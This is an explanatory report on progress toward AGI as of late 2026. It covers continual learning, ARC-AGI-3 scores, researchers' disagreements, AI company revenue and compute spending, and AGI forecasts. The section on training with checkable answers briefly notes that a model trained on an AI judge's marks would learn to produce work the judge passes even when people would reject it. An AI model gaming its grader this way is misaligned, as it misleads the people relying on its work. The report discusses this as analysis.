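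Agents can also keep better records. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won ARC Prize's 2026 award for papers with a method that saves everything the model saw and did, then lets the model search that record with code, so nobody has to decide in advance what to keep. The agents in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) keep files of confirmed rules, ruled-out hypotheses and reusable scripts. They scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, using a compressed open model on a single graphics card with no internet access. Nobody trained the model's parameters on the test games, so everything the agents learned about a game's rules was in their context or files. Frieder credits a combination of many design and training choices, including extra reinforcement learning in one of the chosen entries.

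The ARC-AGI-3 results show learning within a single game. ARC Prize's human testers tried about nine games in 90 minutes, or around ten minutes per game. Patel's test of continual learning is whether an AI video editor, after six months, understands a channel and its audience as well as a human editor would. In June 2025, Patel put the chance of this happening by 2032 at 50%. The ARC-AGI-3 scores make it more likely that an AI could learn a new program or form in an afternoon, but they are much weaker evidence that it could match a human's learning over six months.

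### Why laboratories still teach one skill at a time

In December 2025 Patel questioned why laboratories spend money on training environments, which a whole industry now builds. These are practice versions of software such as a web browser or Excel, where a model rehearses a skill and is graded. Patel argued that this spending is wasted if models will soon learn on the job, because they could then pick up Excel when they needed it. If they won't, he argued, AGI is not close, because people can start work without first rehearsing every program they might use.

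Laboratories now pay doctors and PhDs to write out examples of their reasoning. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, whom Patel quotes, compares this with the expert systems of earlier decades, whose builders paid specialists to put their knowledge into rules. Millidge takes the need for so many examples as a sign that models lack the core of learning, and he now expects AGI somewhat later than he did before.

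One reply Patel considers is that laboratories only need to train a superhuman AI researcher, whose copies can then work out how to learn from experience. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. Besides, laboratories train models to make consultants' slides, a skill an AI researcher would not need.

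The other reply is that teaching a skill once, during training, is more efficient than having every copy learn it separately. Patel accepts this for browsers and other common tools but thinks most jobs depend on skills specific to one workplace. At a dinner, a biologist described deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel argues that other laboratories prepare their slides differently, and that nobody will build a training programme for each small task in each laboratory.

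The macrophage story is a good argument that trained skills alone will not automate whole jobs. The puzzle about laboratories' spending is a weaker argument, because it leaves out how quickly an environment can pay for itself. If an environment costs $1 million and adds $4 million a year to revenue (both figures are invented), it repays its cost in three months, so a laboratory that expected a general learner in two years should still buy it. The slide-making skills can be worth having for the same reason, since consultants' subscriptions help to pay for research. The spending therefore suggests that laboratories do not expect a general learner within months, which is a much weaker claim than that AGI is many years away.

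Practising enough different skills might also teach a model how to learn new ones, a third possibility that is missing from Patel's two options. Language models gained their breadth in a similar way, by predicting text on every subject.

Replies to the June essay also differ over how hard the problem is. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the forecasting scenario AI 2027, gave human-like learning on the job a 50% chance by the end of 2028, because he expected AI to be speeding up research by then. In AI 2027, developers retrain models weekly at first and later daily, on data that increasingly comes from real work. METR's finding at Anthropic supports the premise that research is speeding up, but not the claim that faster research will solve this problem. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thought the lack of such learning looked like a limitation that would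 hold until someone found "a magic trick". Patel expects partial versions of such learning first, and expects rivals to copy each one soon.

### Training on answers that a program can check

Most training environments use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The model attempts a problem many times, a program marks each attempt, and training adjusts the parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. This method works well for mathematics and code. A program can test a piece of code in about a second, so it can mark a thousand attempts in about 17 minutes, and the marks are nearly always right. By contrast, a company can't launch the same product a thousand times to see which attempt went best.

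Long tasks are hard for an AI to learn even when someone can grade the result. In June 2025 Patel pointed out that an AI may have to work at a computer for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, so each attempt is expensive and teaches it little. Mowshowitz replied that Patel's example, preparing tax returns, breaks down into small steps that a program or a second AI can check. This is probably right for filling in forms, but the checkable steps are less obvious in deciding whether to hire someone.

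An AI could do the marking instead, but the AI judge on the Remote Labor Index passed nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as people did. A model trained on that judge's marks would mostly learn to produce work that the judge passes, even if people would reject it.

Ryan Greenblatt thinks people learn at work in much the same way, by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. In the reply to Patel, Greenblatt names two things that models do worse. They are poor at judging their own work reliably when they are also trying to score well, and they learn less from each attempt. Greenblatt sees both as matters of degree and says AI was already improving at them. Greenblatt also thinks AI might take over AI research before it matches the best people at learning from few examples.

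Patel was more doubtful in December 2025 and cited an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord inferred from a few published charts that a gain as large as the one between two generations of GPT would take about a million times more computing power for reinforcement learning. Models have improved a great deal since then, and it is very unlikely that this took anything close to a millionfold increase. But developers also improved other parts of training, so this progress does not show how much further reinforcement learning alone can improve models.

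A more important question is whether skill learned on checkable tasks carries over to tasks the model wasn't trained on. The clearest evidence from 2026 that some of it does comes from ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 replays from the spring, when the two models scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The models often understood what a single action did but misunderstood the game as a whole. They sometimes dropped a correct idea or stuck with a wrong one. GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. Many reports compared the 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, but those scores came from different set-ups, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out.

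Astra also learned quickly. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions successful players needed on each level. With its reasoning preserved, Astra beat that median on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions on average. ARC Prize had expected people to need fewer actions than AI even after AI could solve the games.

How far this counts as transfer depends on what OpenAI trained Astra to do, which outsiders do not know. In February, before the test came out, François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI series, warned that scores would rise fast if laboratories targeted it directly. Practising on thousands of similar games might teach a model only how such games tend to work, or it might teach a more general way of exploring unfamiliar situations, which would answer Patel's puzzle.

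The games also have fixed rules and a definite way to win, so success at them is evidence that models can transfer their skills to unfamiliar tasks with checkable answers, but much weaker evidence that they can do so for work that needs judgement. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that Astra would probably do best where answers can be verified and have many problems with open-ended tasks. Other results from 2026 fit that prediction fairly well. For example, Astra scored much lower on AutomationBench, and METR could not get a single useful test design from any model. Better test designs from the next models would be evidence against Marcus's view in a way that higher game scores would not.

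### Chollet, Sutskever and LeCun

Three prominent researchers disagree with Patel about what current models lack. Chollet's view is the easiest to test, because he built the tests. Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, a company that aims to build AI far more capable than people. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, was chief AI scientist at Meta until late 2025. The last column lists results that would count against each claim.

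| Who | What models lack | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Chollet | Learning new skills as efficiently as people do, beyond what training covered | High scores on new kinds of puzzle that no laboratory has prepared for |
| Sutskever | Generalising from few examples | A model that learns an unfamiliar trade from about as much practice as a person |
| LeCun | An internal model of the physical world, for predicting the results of actions and planning | A robot run by a language model that learns chores in a strange home within hours |

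Chollet has moved furthest towards the optimists. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. In January 2026, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues still found in *ARC Prize 2025* that the best models' reasoning was limited by what their training had covered. After Astra's results, Chollet said that progress was twice as fast as predicted and brought forward the expected date of AGI, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI, because the games are small and closed compared with the real world. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, will test whether AI can come up with new ideas as well as apply known ones.

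Sutskever argued to Patel in November 2025 that models generalise poorly, and he compared two students to explain why. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models are like a more extreme version of the first. This would explain how a model can excel at mathematics and still do office work badly. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 weaken the claim, because it needed less experience of each game than most people do. But like the first student, Astra had far more practice beforehand, in its case at other things.

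LeCun argues that text contains too little information about how the physical world behaves, and that a system has to learn this largely from video and other sensory data. Astra's notes on the games are some evidence against a broad version of this view. As it played, the model invented a shorthand to record where objects were, how they interacted and which moves had to come next. Marcus, who spent nearly a decade arguing that AI needs explicit models of this sort, felt vindicated, but asked how robust the ability is. The games also use grids of coloured squares, which are very different from the everyday physical settings that LeCun's claim is mainly about.

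Robots offer a better test. Patel notes that people can learn to operate today's robots by remote control with very little practice, so the hardware is already good enough for useful work. Yet companies collect data from a thousand homes to teach a robot to pick up dishes. This supports LeCun and Patel about equally, because a robot that learned better would need less data, and one with a better model of the world might too. The difficulty of training robots matters less for Legg's minimal AGI, which covers only cognitive tasks, than for replacing people in most physical jobs.

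### Gaps that have already closed

Critics have named missing abilities before. Patel says general understanding, learning from a few examples and reasoning each once looked like the last big obstacle, and admits that in 2020 a model like Gemini 3 would have seemed certain to automate half of knowledge work. Scores on the ARC-AGI tests show the same pattern.

| Test | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
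| ARC-AGI-1 | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 75.7% (o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2, competition | 24% (2025) | 91.25% (2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, own notes only | 0.43% (GPT-5.5, spring 2026) | 81.2% (Fable 5.2, late 2026) |

Willison (2024) quotes a post in which Chollet said that o3's result showed a kind of adaptation to new tasks never seen in earlier GPT models. ARC Prize now lists GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

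This history is evidence against treating a current gap as permanent, or assuming that it will take a decade to close because nobody yet knows how to close it. It is also evidence against expecting the next gap's closing to bring AGI, since companies still reported modest gains after each of these abilities arrived. Patel likewise predicts that by 2030 laboratories will have made significant progress on continual learning and will earn hundreds of billions of dollars, but that other missing abilities will have come to light. If so, the lack of continual learning is not the single cause of both problems.

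Other evidence also points to several causes. Freelancers on the Remote Labor Index often work from only a brief and some files, without months on the job to learn from, yet AI fails most of those projects. Greenblatt made a similar point about software in 2025, when agents mostly failed because they got confused or planned badly, well before a lack of knowledge about a particular workplace became the limit. A lack of continual learning also cannot explain why McKinsey found large gains mostly at firms that had redesigned their work, since the models available to all firms lacked it.

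The timing of McKinsey's 2026 survey makes Chollet's explanation more plausible. The best models had scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 by then, so a lack of adaptability could have held back companies' returns. It may be much less of an obstacle now, at least for firms that buy the best models. Cheaper models still lag far behind. In October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. If adaptability was the main obstacle, firms that switched to the best models in late 2026 should report clearly larger gains during 2027 than similar firms that stayed with cheap ones. If their gains stay small, the obstacle is more likely to be the models' poor judgement, their difficulty learning over months, or the firms themselves.

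## Whether AI revenue can pay for the path to AGI

Small gains in business could also delay AGI directly, by reducing the money available for it. AI companies use money from customers and investors to buy the computing power they need to train models and run experiments. If customers who gain little from AI stop paying for it, or investors stop expecting them to pay, the companies can buy less computing power and research slows. By December 2026 this had not happened. Anthropic's revenue roughly covered its costs, but OpenAI still relied on investors for about half of its spending, and its revenue had stopped growing that autumn.

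### Revenue and spending

AI companies usually report their sales as annualised revenue, roughly the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $100 billion by July 2026.

Newer figures are higher. Anthropic's are more reliable than OpenAI's because it had to publish detailed accounts before selling shares to the public in November. Sacra's *Anthropic* summarises those accounts and adds its own estimate of annualised revenue. For OpenAI, The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports what the company told investors, and *曝 OpenAI 今年 Q4 营收未能跟上内部目标* (杨, 2026) cites people familiar with its finances.

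| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 47% | Nearly 50% |
| Adjusted operating margin, April to June | 19% | −150% |
| Adjusted operating margin, July to September | 15% | −109% |
| Latest annualised revenue | $80 billion (October, Sacra's estimate) | $50 billion (November) |

A margin of −109% means OpenAI spent $2.09 for every dollar it received. Its margin improved over the summer because revenue grew faster than costs, but its loss still grew, to about $10.9 billion according to GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026). The adjusted figures exclude some costs, such as Anthropic's stock-based pay, and the two companies may exclude different ones.

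OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September and still $50 billion at the end of November. That was nearly 20% below the company's target, according to The News International's *OpenAI unveils l fourth-quarter internal revenue targets* (2026). 杨 attributes much of the pause in growth to a lukewarm response to GPT-6.2. Two flat months after a strong quarter are too few to show that revenue has hit a ceiling. Annualised revenue also depends on accounting choices, and Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, reports that OpenAI's figure came down from about $70 billion partly because of these choices.

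Spending on data centres is much larger. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of $765 billion for AI-related capital spending in 2026, rising to $1.6 trillion by 2031. Epoch AI puts the current rate at close to $1 trillion a year. Some of this money is borrowed. Reuters reported in November 2026 that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year.

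If the industry spent $765 billion every year, $765 billion of buildings and equipment would eventually wear out every year, however long each item lasted. Customers would have to pay at least that much each year for the spending to be worthwhile. OpenAI and Anthropic's latest combined annualised revenue is about $130 billion, or a sixth of that amount. This comparison is a little harsh, because the same spending also supports advertising, search and the cloud companies' own AI products. Epoch AI thinks that most AI computing power probably does not go to the most advanced models.

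### Why revenue grows while customers gain little

AI companies' revenue can grow quickly while their customers' profits stay flat. If a firm with $100 million in sales and $10 million in profit starts paying $200,000 a year for AI that saves it $300,000 in other costs, its profit margin rises from 10% to 10.1%. If the AI saved only $200,000, the margin would not change. Revenue of $130 billion is about a quarter of 1% of the wages employers pay worldwide, so AI companies could grow several times larger before their customers' accounts showed much effect in either direction.

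The spending is also concentrated among heavy users, which a survey can miss because it counts every company once. Anthropic had about 11,900 customers that each brought in over $100,000 in the year to September 2026. They provided 74% of its revenue, or $2.2 million each on average. A year earlier it had 950 such customers, according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. A few thousand heavy users could account for most of the industry's growth even if the typical company in McKinsey's or PwC's survey barely used AI.

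Some of these customers must believe they are getting good value, since Sacra reports that Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before. But a company can increase its use of AI before it knows whether the spending is worthwhile, and by the summer many had doubts. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes a phase of "sticker shock" and cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, which concluded that "the value didn't arrive". OpenAI's Sam Altman called worries about cost the fairest criticism of AI so far.

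Better evidence will come when companies renew their budgets. If they keep paying at the new level for a couple of years without visible benefit, it will be hard to explain the spending as experimentation. Anthropic's revenue is too recent for this test, since the company earned seven times as much in the first nine months of 2026 as in all of 2025.

### How much of the revenue might not last

Businesses provide most of the revenue at both Anthropic and OpenAI. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic earned 79% of its revenue from usage-based fees and 21% from subscriptions, which both individuals and businesses buy. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) describes the usage fees as coming from enterprise customers. At OpenAI, where individual subscribers used to matter more, the share of revenue from businesses passed half in the third quarter,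 according to Blake.

The share that comes from coding is harder to find because customers can pay for Claude Code through either a subscription or usage fees, which splits its revenue between Anthropic's two categories. Blake names coding agents as one of three causes of OpenAI's growth in business sales, along with a new model and a product for office work. If coding provides a large share, revenue could level off once most software companies have adopted agents, unless models become as useful in other kinds of work.

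Other AI companies are also important customers, because many build their products on another company's model, but they can leave quickly. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Such a switch reduces one lab's revenue but leaves the labs' total revenue unchanged. The total would fall if the start-ups ran out of venture capital or moved to open models that were cheaper to run.

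Anthropic's accounts show how exposed its revenue is, though not how much of it will disappear:

- Customers had contracted for $13.8 billion of future purchases at the end of September, which is less than two and a half months' revenue at the third quarter's pace. Most of the rest can leave with little or no notice.
- The five largest customers provided about 25% of revenue over nine months, falling to 21% in the third quarter.
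- Customers who broke Anthropic's terms or usage policy provided an estimated 5% to 7%, which it would lose if it enforced its rules fully.

These groups overlap, so their shares can't be added together. Revenue also depends closely on research. Models no more than six months old bring in over 80% of Anthropic's current revenue, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). A laboratory that cut its research to save money could therefore lose many of its customers to a rival within a year. This makes the link between funding and progress more dangerous, because a fall in revenue could slow research, which could reduce revenue again.

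### Who is paying for the computing power

Most of the profit so far has gone to equipment suppliers. Slok estimates operating margins of 41% for suppliers of chips and equipment, against −59% for companies that sell models and applications. The −59% average fits neither Anthropic nor OpenAI well, but the contrast between the two groups is real. Nvidia alone took in $75.2 billion from data centres in a single quarter earlier in 2026, nearly three times what OpenAI and Anthropic together received from their customers between July and September.

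Investors cover the difference, and some of them are also suppliers. In an arrangement called circular financing, a chip maker might buy $10 billion of a laboratory's shares, and the laboratory might use the money to buy the chip maker's chips. The chip maker can then report $10 billion of sales even though nobody outside the arrangement has paid for any AI. If outside customers never arrive, the chip maker loses both the value of the shares and its future sales to the laboratory. The Bank of England warned in November 2026 that financing for AI had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one company more likely to spread to others. It also said that share prices still looked stretched on some measures and depended on AI delivering the expected profits.

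Anthropic's share sale included an arrangement of this kind. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the company was due to raise $79.4 billion from the public, and that seven partners, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares. Anthropic has also committed at least $121 billion to Google, one of its largest suppliers of computing power. But the partners' $26 billion is less than the $33.2 billion that Anthropic received from customers in nine months, so this circular money adds to real demand rather than replacing it.

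Some suppliers also share the risk of the loans. Epoch AI describes how lenders such as insurers and credit funds finance Anthropic's chips against its promise to make payments over many years, with Google and the chip designer Broadcom making those payments more dependable. It concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading laboratories' computing power. That conclusion holds only while the companies behind the loans are healthy, and a stall in AI would hurt them at the same time as the laboratories.

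In a July note for Apollo, Slok (2026) described how such a stall might spread. Analysts expected the big cloud companies' free cash flow to more than double over the following years. If that money arrived late, the companies would still have to pay for the data centres they had ordered, so their profits would fall. Their shares would drop and take the rest of the market with them, because a few technology companies make up so much of it. The cloud companies would then borrow more, just when lenders had become more cautious.

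Investors were already nervous by the end of October. Vellante (2026), in *Can enterprise AI pay for the boom?*, describes an almost 1,000-point fall in the Nasdaq share index after the cloud companies reported results, and blames it partly on heavy spending and negative cash flow at Amazon's cloud business. Vellante thinks the greatest danger will come when the supply of computing power catches up with demand before ordinary businesses have learned to profit from AI, and picks 2029 as the riskiest year.

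A crash would not show that the technology had failed. Wang and Chen point out that the internet became central to the economy even though many internet companies were wildly overvalued in the late 1990s. They see a similar mix in AI, with solid profits at the largest chip and cloud companies and more fragile valuations among model developers, small application companies and speculative data centres. That is only partly reassuring for anyone forecasting AGI, because the model developers do the research.

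### How long Anthropic's money would last

Anthropic has promised to buy far more computing power than it can currently afford. Its filing lists $895 billion of purchases and leases, with about $448 billion due before 2031 and $70 billion due within a year of September 2026. Tully calculates that Anthropic could not cancel about 70% of the main contracts in the original filing. Anthropic's customers are mostly free to leave, so it could lose revenue and still have to pay for those contracts.

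Its accounts allow a rough test of what would happen if revenue stayed at the third quarter's pace of $68 billion a year. This assumes that its promises cover all its computing power and that its other costs stay at about $18 billion a year.

| From October 2026 to the end of 2030 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue from customers | $288 billion |
| Cash and short-term investments in September | $132 billion |
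| November share sale, including partners | $105 billion |
| Total available | $525 billion |
| Computing power already promised | $448 billion |
| Other costs | $77 billion |
| Total needed | $525 billion |

On these assumptions, the money lasts until almost exactly the end of 2030. If revenue fell by half instead, it would run out around the summer of 2029. Neither case is a forecast, since a company in that position would try to renegotiate its contracts, raise prices or borrow, and lenders would lose confidence long before the money ran out. But the test suggests that a levelling-off in business demand, without a fall, would not force Anthropic to give up the computing power it has ordered for the next few years. It would limit what the company could order for the years after that.

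OpenAI is less able to operate without new investment. If investors stopped funding it and it had no savings, it would have to cut its spending by about half. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that the company remains far from profitable. OpenAI could reduce its losses by training fewer new models, but it would risk losing customers to laboratories that kept training them.

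Laboratories would probably protect research for as long as they could. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as describing a business plan built around AI that improves AI, with Anthropic expecting to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. However, Anthropic has little computing power left to shift to research. It spent about $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and Kahn puts the cost of serving its customers at only $2.4 billion. Most of the rest presumably went into research and training, so even if Anthropic stopped serving customers altogether, it would have only about a third more for research, and it would have no revenue.

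### If spending on computing power stopped growing

Flat spending would slow progress without stopping it, because chips get cheaper and researchers find better methods. Suppose a laboratory's computing power had been growing fourfold a year, and cheaper chips alone would have made it grow 1.4-fold. If the laboratory then kept its spending flat, its computing power would still grow 1.4-fold a year. Measured in doublings, that is about a quarter of the old rate.

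Cotra estimates that growth in computing power has produced between a third and a half of all AI progress, and better methods have produced the rest. If spending stops growing, how much progress slows will depend on whether methods keep improving at the same rate. They may not, because experiments need computing power too. The table shows the resulting pace of progress and how long it would take to reach AGI if it had been three years away at the old pace.

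| Share of past progress from computing power | Better methods come as fast as before | Better methods come half as fast |
|---|---|---|
| A third | 75% of the old pace (4 years) | 41% (7.2 years) |
| A half | 62% of the old pace (4.8 years) | 37% (8.1 years) |

If spending stopped growing now, AGI could therefore move from the end of 2029 to somewhere between the end of 2030 and early 2035. A later stop would cause a shorter delay. If spending grew until the end of 2028, one year of work would remain, and in the slowest case in the table that work would take 2.7 years.

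Several things would partly offset the lost computing power. AI could make up for some of it by taking over more of the research, though it would be competing for the same chips. Falling demand would also make the chips cheaper. Suppliers with a 41% margin could cut their prices by about a quarter and still keep a 20% margin, so the same money would buy roughly 36% more equipment. And because the leading laboratories use only a minority of the world's AI computing power, they could keep expanding for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI expects them to exhaust this option within a few years, after which their computing power could grow only as fast as total production. Keeping up the present pace would then require far more spending, which is already near $1 trillion a year.

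Falling costs might seem to make up for all of this. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. On that trend, a laboratory with a flat budget could do 13 times as much each year as the year before, far more than the fourfold growth in the illustration.

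But the estimate measures the price of what models can already do. Once a laboratory has built a model that reaches a certain score, it and its rivals can find smaller, cheaper models that match it. Building the first model to reach a higher score usually requires more training and more experiments. Part of the fall may also come from competition, which lowers the price to customers without lowering the cost of running the models.

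Cheaper models create new ability on some tasks by making repeated attempts affordable. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a mathematics problem, 13 independent attempts give it a 49% chance of solving it at least once, and a proof checker can pick out the correct answer. Thirteen attempts at a business plan are much less useful if nobody can tell which one is best, and no number of attempts will help with something the model cannot do at all. Falling costs therefore help most with work that can be checked, where AI is already strongest.

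Lower prices also reduce revenue unless customers use more. Anthropic estimates that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. That is small compared with the growth in use over the same months, and customers who keep moving to the newest models don't get the full 13-fold reduction in their bills. If they decided that last year's models were good enough, they would pay a fraction of the price for the same work. Their returns from AI would improve, but the laboratories would have much less to spend on building the next model.

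## Forecasts and their record

Investors will fund work toward AGI only while they expect results soon enough. Published forecasts of when AGI will arrive range from 2027 to the second half of the century, partly because forecasters define it differently. Over the past 18 months, most people who forecast AI's test scores and revenue underestimated them, while some company leaders and managers overestimated its effects on work.

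### Who expects AGI, and when

The boldest recent forecast came from Nathan Benaich of the investment firm Air Street Capital, who ended the nine predictions in October's State of AI Report with "AGI 2027" but did not define AGI. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will score the forecast a year from now without knowing what it means. Benaich grades his own predictions, and of the previous year's ten he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

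Legg's forecast is easier to interpret because he has defined minimal AGI. In November 2026, Digg reported that he put the chance of it before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. Hassabis, who defines AGI as having the full range of human cognitive abilities, expects it in two to three years. Kanchwala reports that earlier in 2026 Hassabis gave a range of three to five years.

Amodei's best-known forecast is nearly due. At Davos in January 2025, as Kanchwala recounts, he thought it would take two or three years to build AI that was "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks", which means between January 2027 and January 2028. Two months later Anthropic told the US government to expect powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the research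 organisation RAND, reports that in January 2026 Amodei said models would perform like Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years, the same window as the Davos forecast. The Davos forecast has not come true so far, since Anthropic's best public model still fails most projects on the Remote Labor Index, but its deadline has not passed.

The AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario, now gives some of the earliest dates of any detailed forecast. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive during 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. The term means that an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before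 2028.

Others expect a much longer wait. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that AGI was a decade away. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, has said that AGI, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, is decades away. A Forecasting Research Institute panel also gives late dates. It includes AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and "superforecasters", who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments. The panel uses a strict definition of AGI, given in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The AI must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

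| Who, and when they said it | What they expect | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Benaich, October 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Legg, November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% chance before 2028 |
| Amodei, January 2025 | Better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | January 2027 to January 2028 |
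| Hassabis, October 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | About 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus, a forecasting platform, early 2026 | The platform's own criteria, easier than many definitions | Median about 2033 |
| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The panel's strict definition | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Experts on the same panel | The same | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

The median expert gave only an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the experts gave a 25% chance of it by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039, which doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

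Legg and nearly all of these experts could be right. By the end of 2027, an AI might do every cognitive task that ordinary people can do, yet AI might still take decades to beat nine in ten professionals in the last few occupations at an acceptable price. The disagreement with Lifland and colleagues is harder to reconcile, because AI that could automate all white-collar work would satisfy most of the panel's definition.

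In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents, mainly academics, thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to reach AGI, as BCG reports. People often cite this result as evidence for late dates, but the question was about a method, so someone could answer "very unlikely" and still expect a new idea to lead to AGI in 2028. It is also unclear how much of laboratories' work since then counts as scaling up the approaches of early 2025. The survey is better evidence that researchers thought current approaches lacked something than that they thought AGI was far away.

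### Extending a trend

Many of the early dates forecast for artificial general intelligence come from taking a measure that has grown steadily and working out when it will reach some threshold. The date depends heavily on the threshold, which is usually a guess.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, used this method to forecast an "automated coder", an AI so useful that its developer would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for coding. Kokotajlo had assumed that this would require an 80% time horizon of three years. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he lowered the requirement to one year. He also cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four.

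A rough version of the sum shows what such changes do. On 20 April 2026 the longest 80% horizon that METR had published was about 1.5 hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so the number of doublings needed is

log₂(2,000 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 10.4

| Horizon required | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | Autumn 2031 | Spring 2030 |
| One year | Early 2031 | Autumn 2029 |

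The two changes together bring the date forward by two years. Kokotajlo's own median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Both of his dates are earlier than the simple sum would give, presumably because progress in his model speeds up as AI takes over more of the research.

By August his group was less happy with this method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. That measure is closer to what they want to predict, but it is hard to separate from engineers' beliefs about their own speed, and METR's trials showed how wrong those beliefs can be.

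Sarma and colleagues think trends in computing power are among the more reliable signals because they measure physical equipment. Trends in test scores are less reliable because developers aim for the tests, which makes the scores a worse measure of anything broader. No trend can predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

### Modelling faster research

A trend can also change if AI speeds up its own development, so some forecasters model that feedback. The AI Futures Project's model generates many possible futures, each with different assumptions about how well AI can replace researchers and how much that helps.

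METR's findings at Anthropic surprised Lifland and colleagues, who took them to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of that by November 2026. They then discarded the simulated futures that did not match the findings. In the rest, the superhuman AI researcher typically arrived in February 2027. When they also required the simulations to show a smaller speed-up in May 2026, the date moved later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

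It was reasonable to change the forecast after such a surprise, but the surprise is also a reason to doubt the model. Futures that were very unlikely under the model might match METR's figure for the wrong reasons, and the group could not draw strong conclusions about what it had got wrong. The methods are also not independent, because they rely heavily on evidence from a single company. METR thought the total acceleration could easily be as low as 1.3 times, in which case a forecast based on 1.7 would have to move later again.

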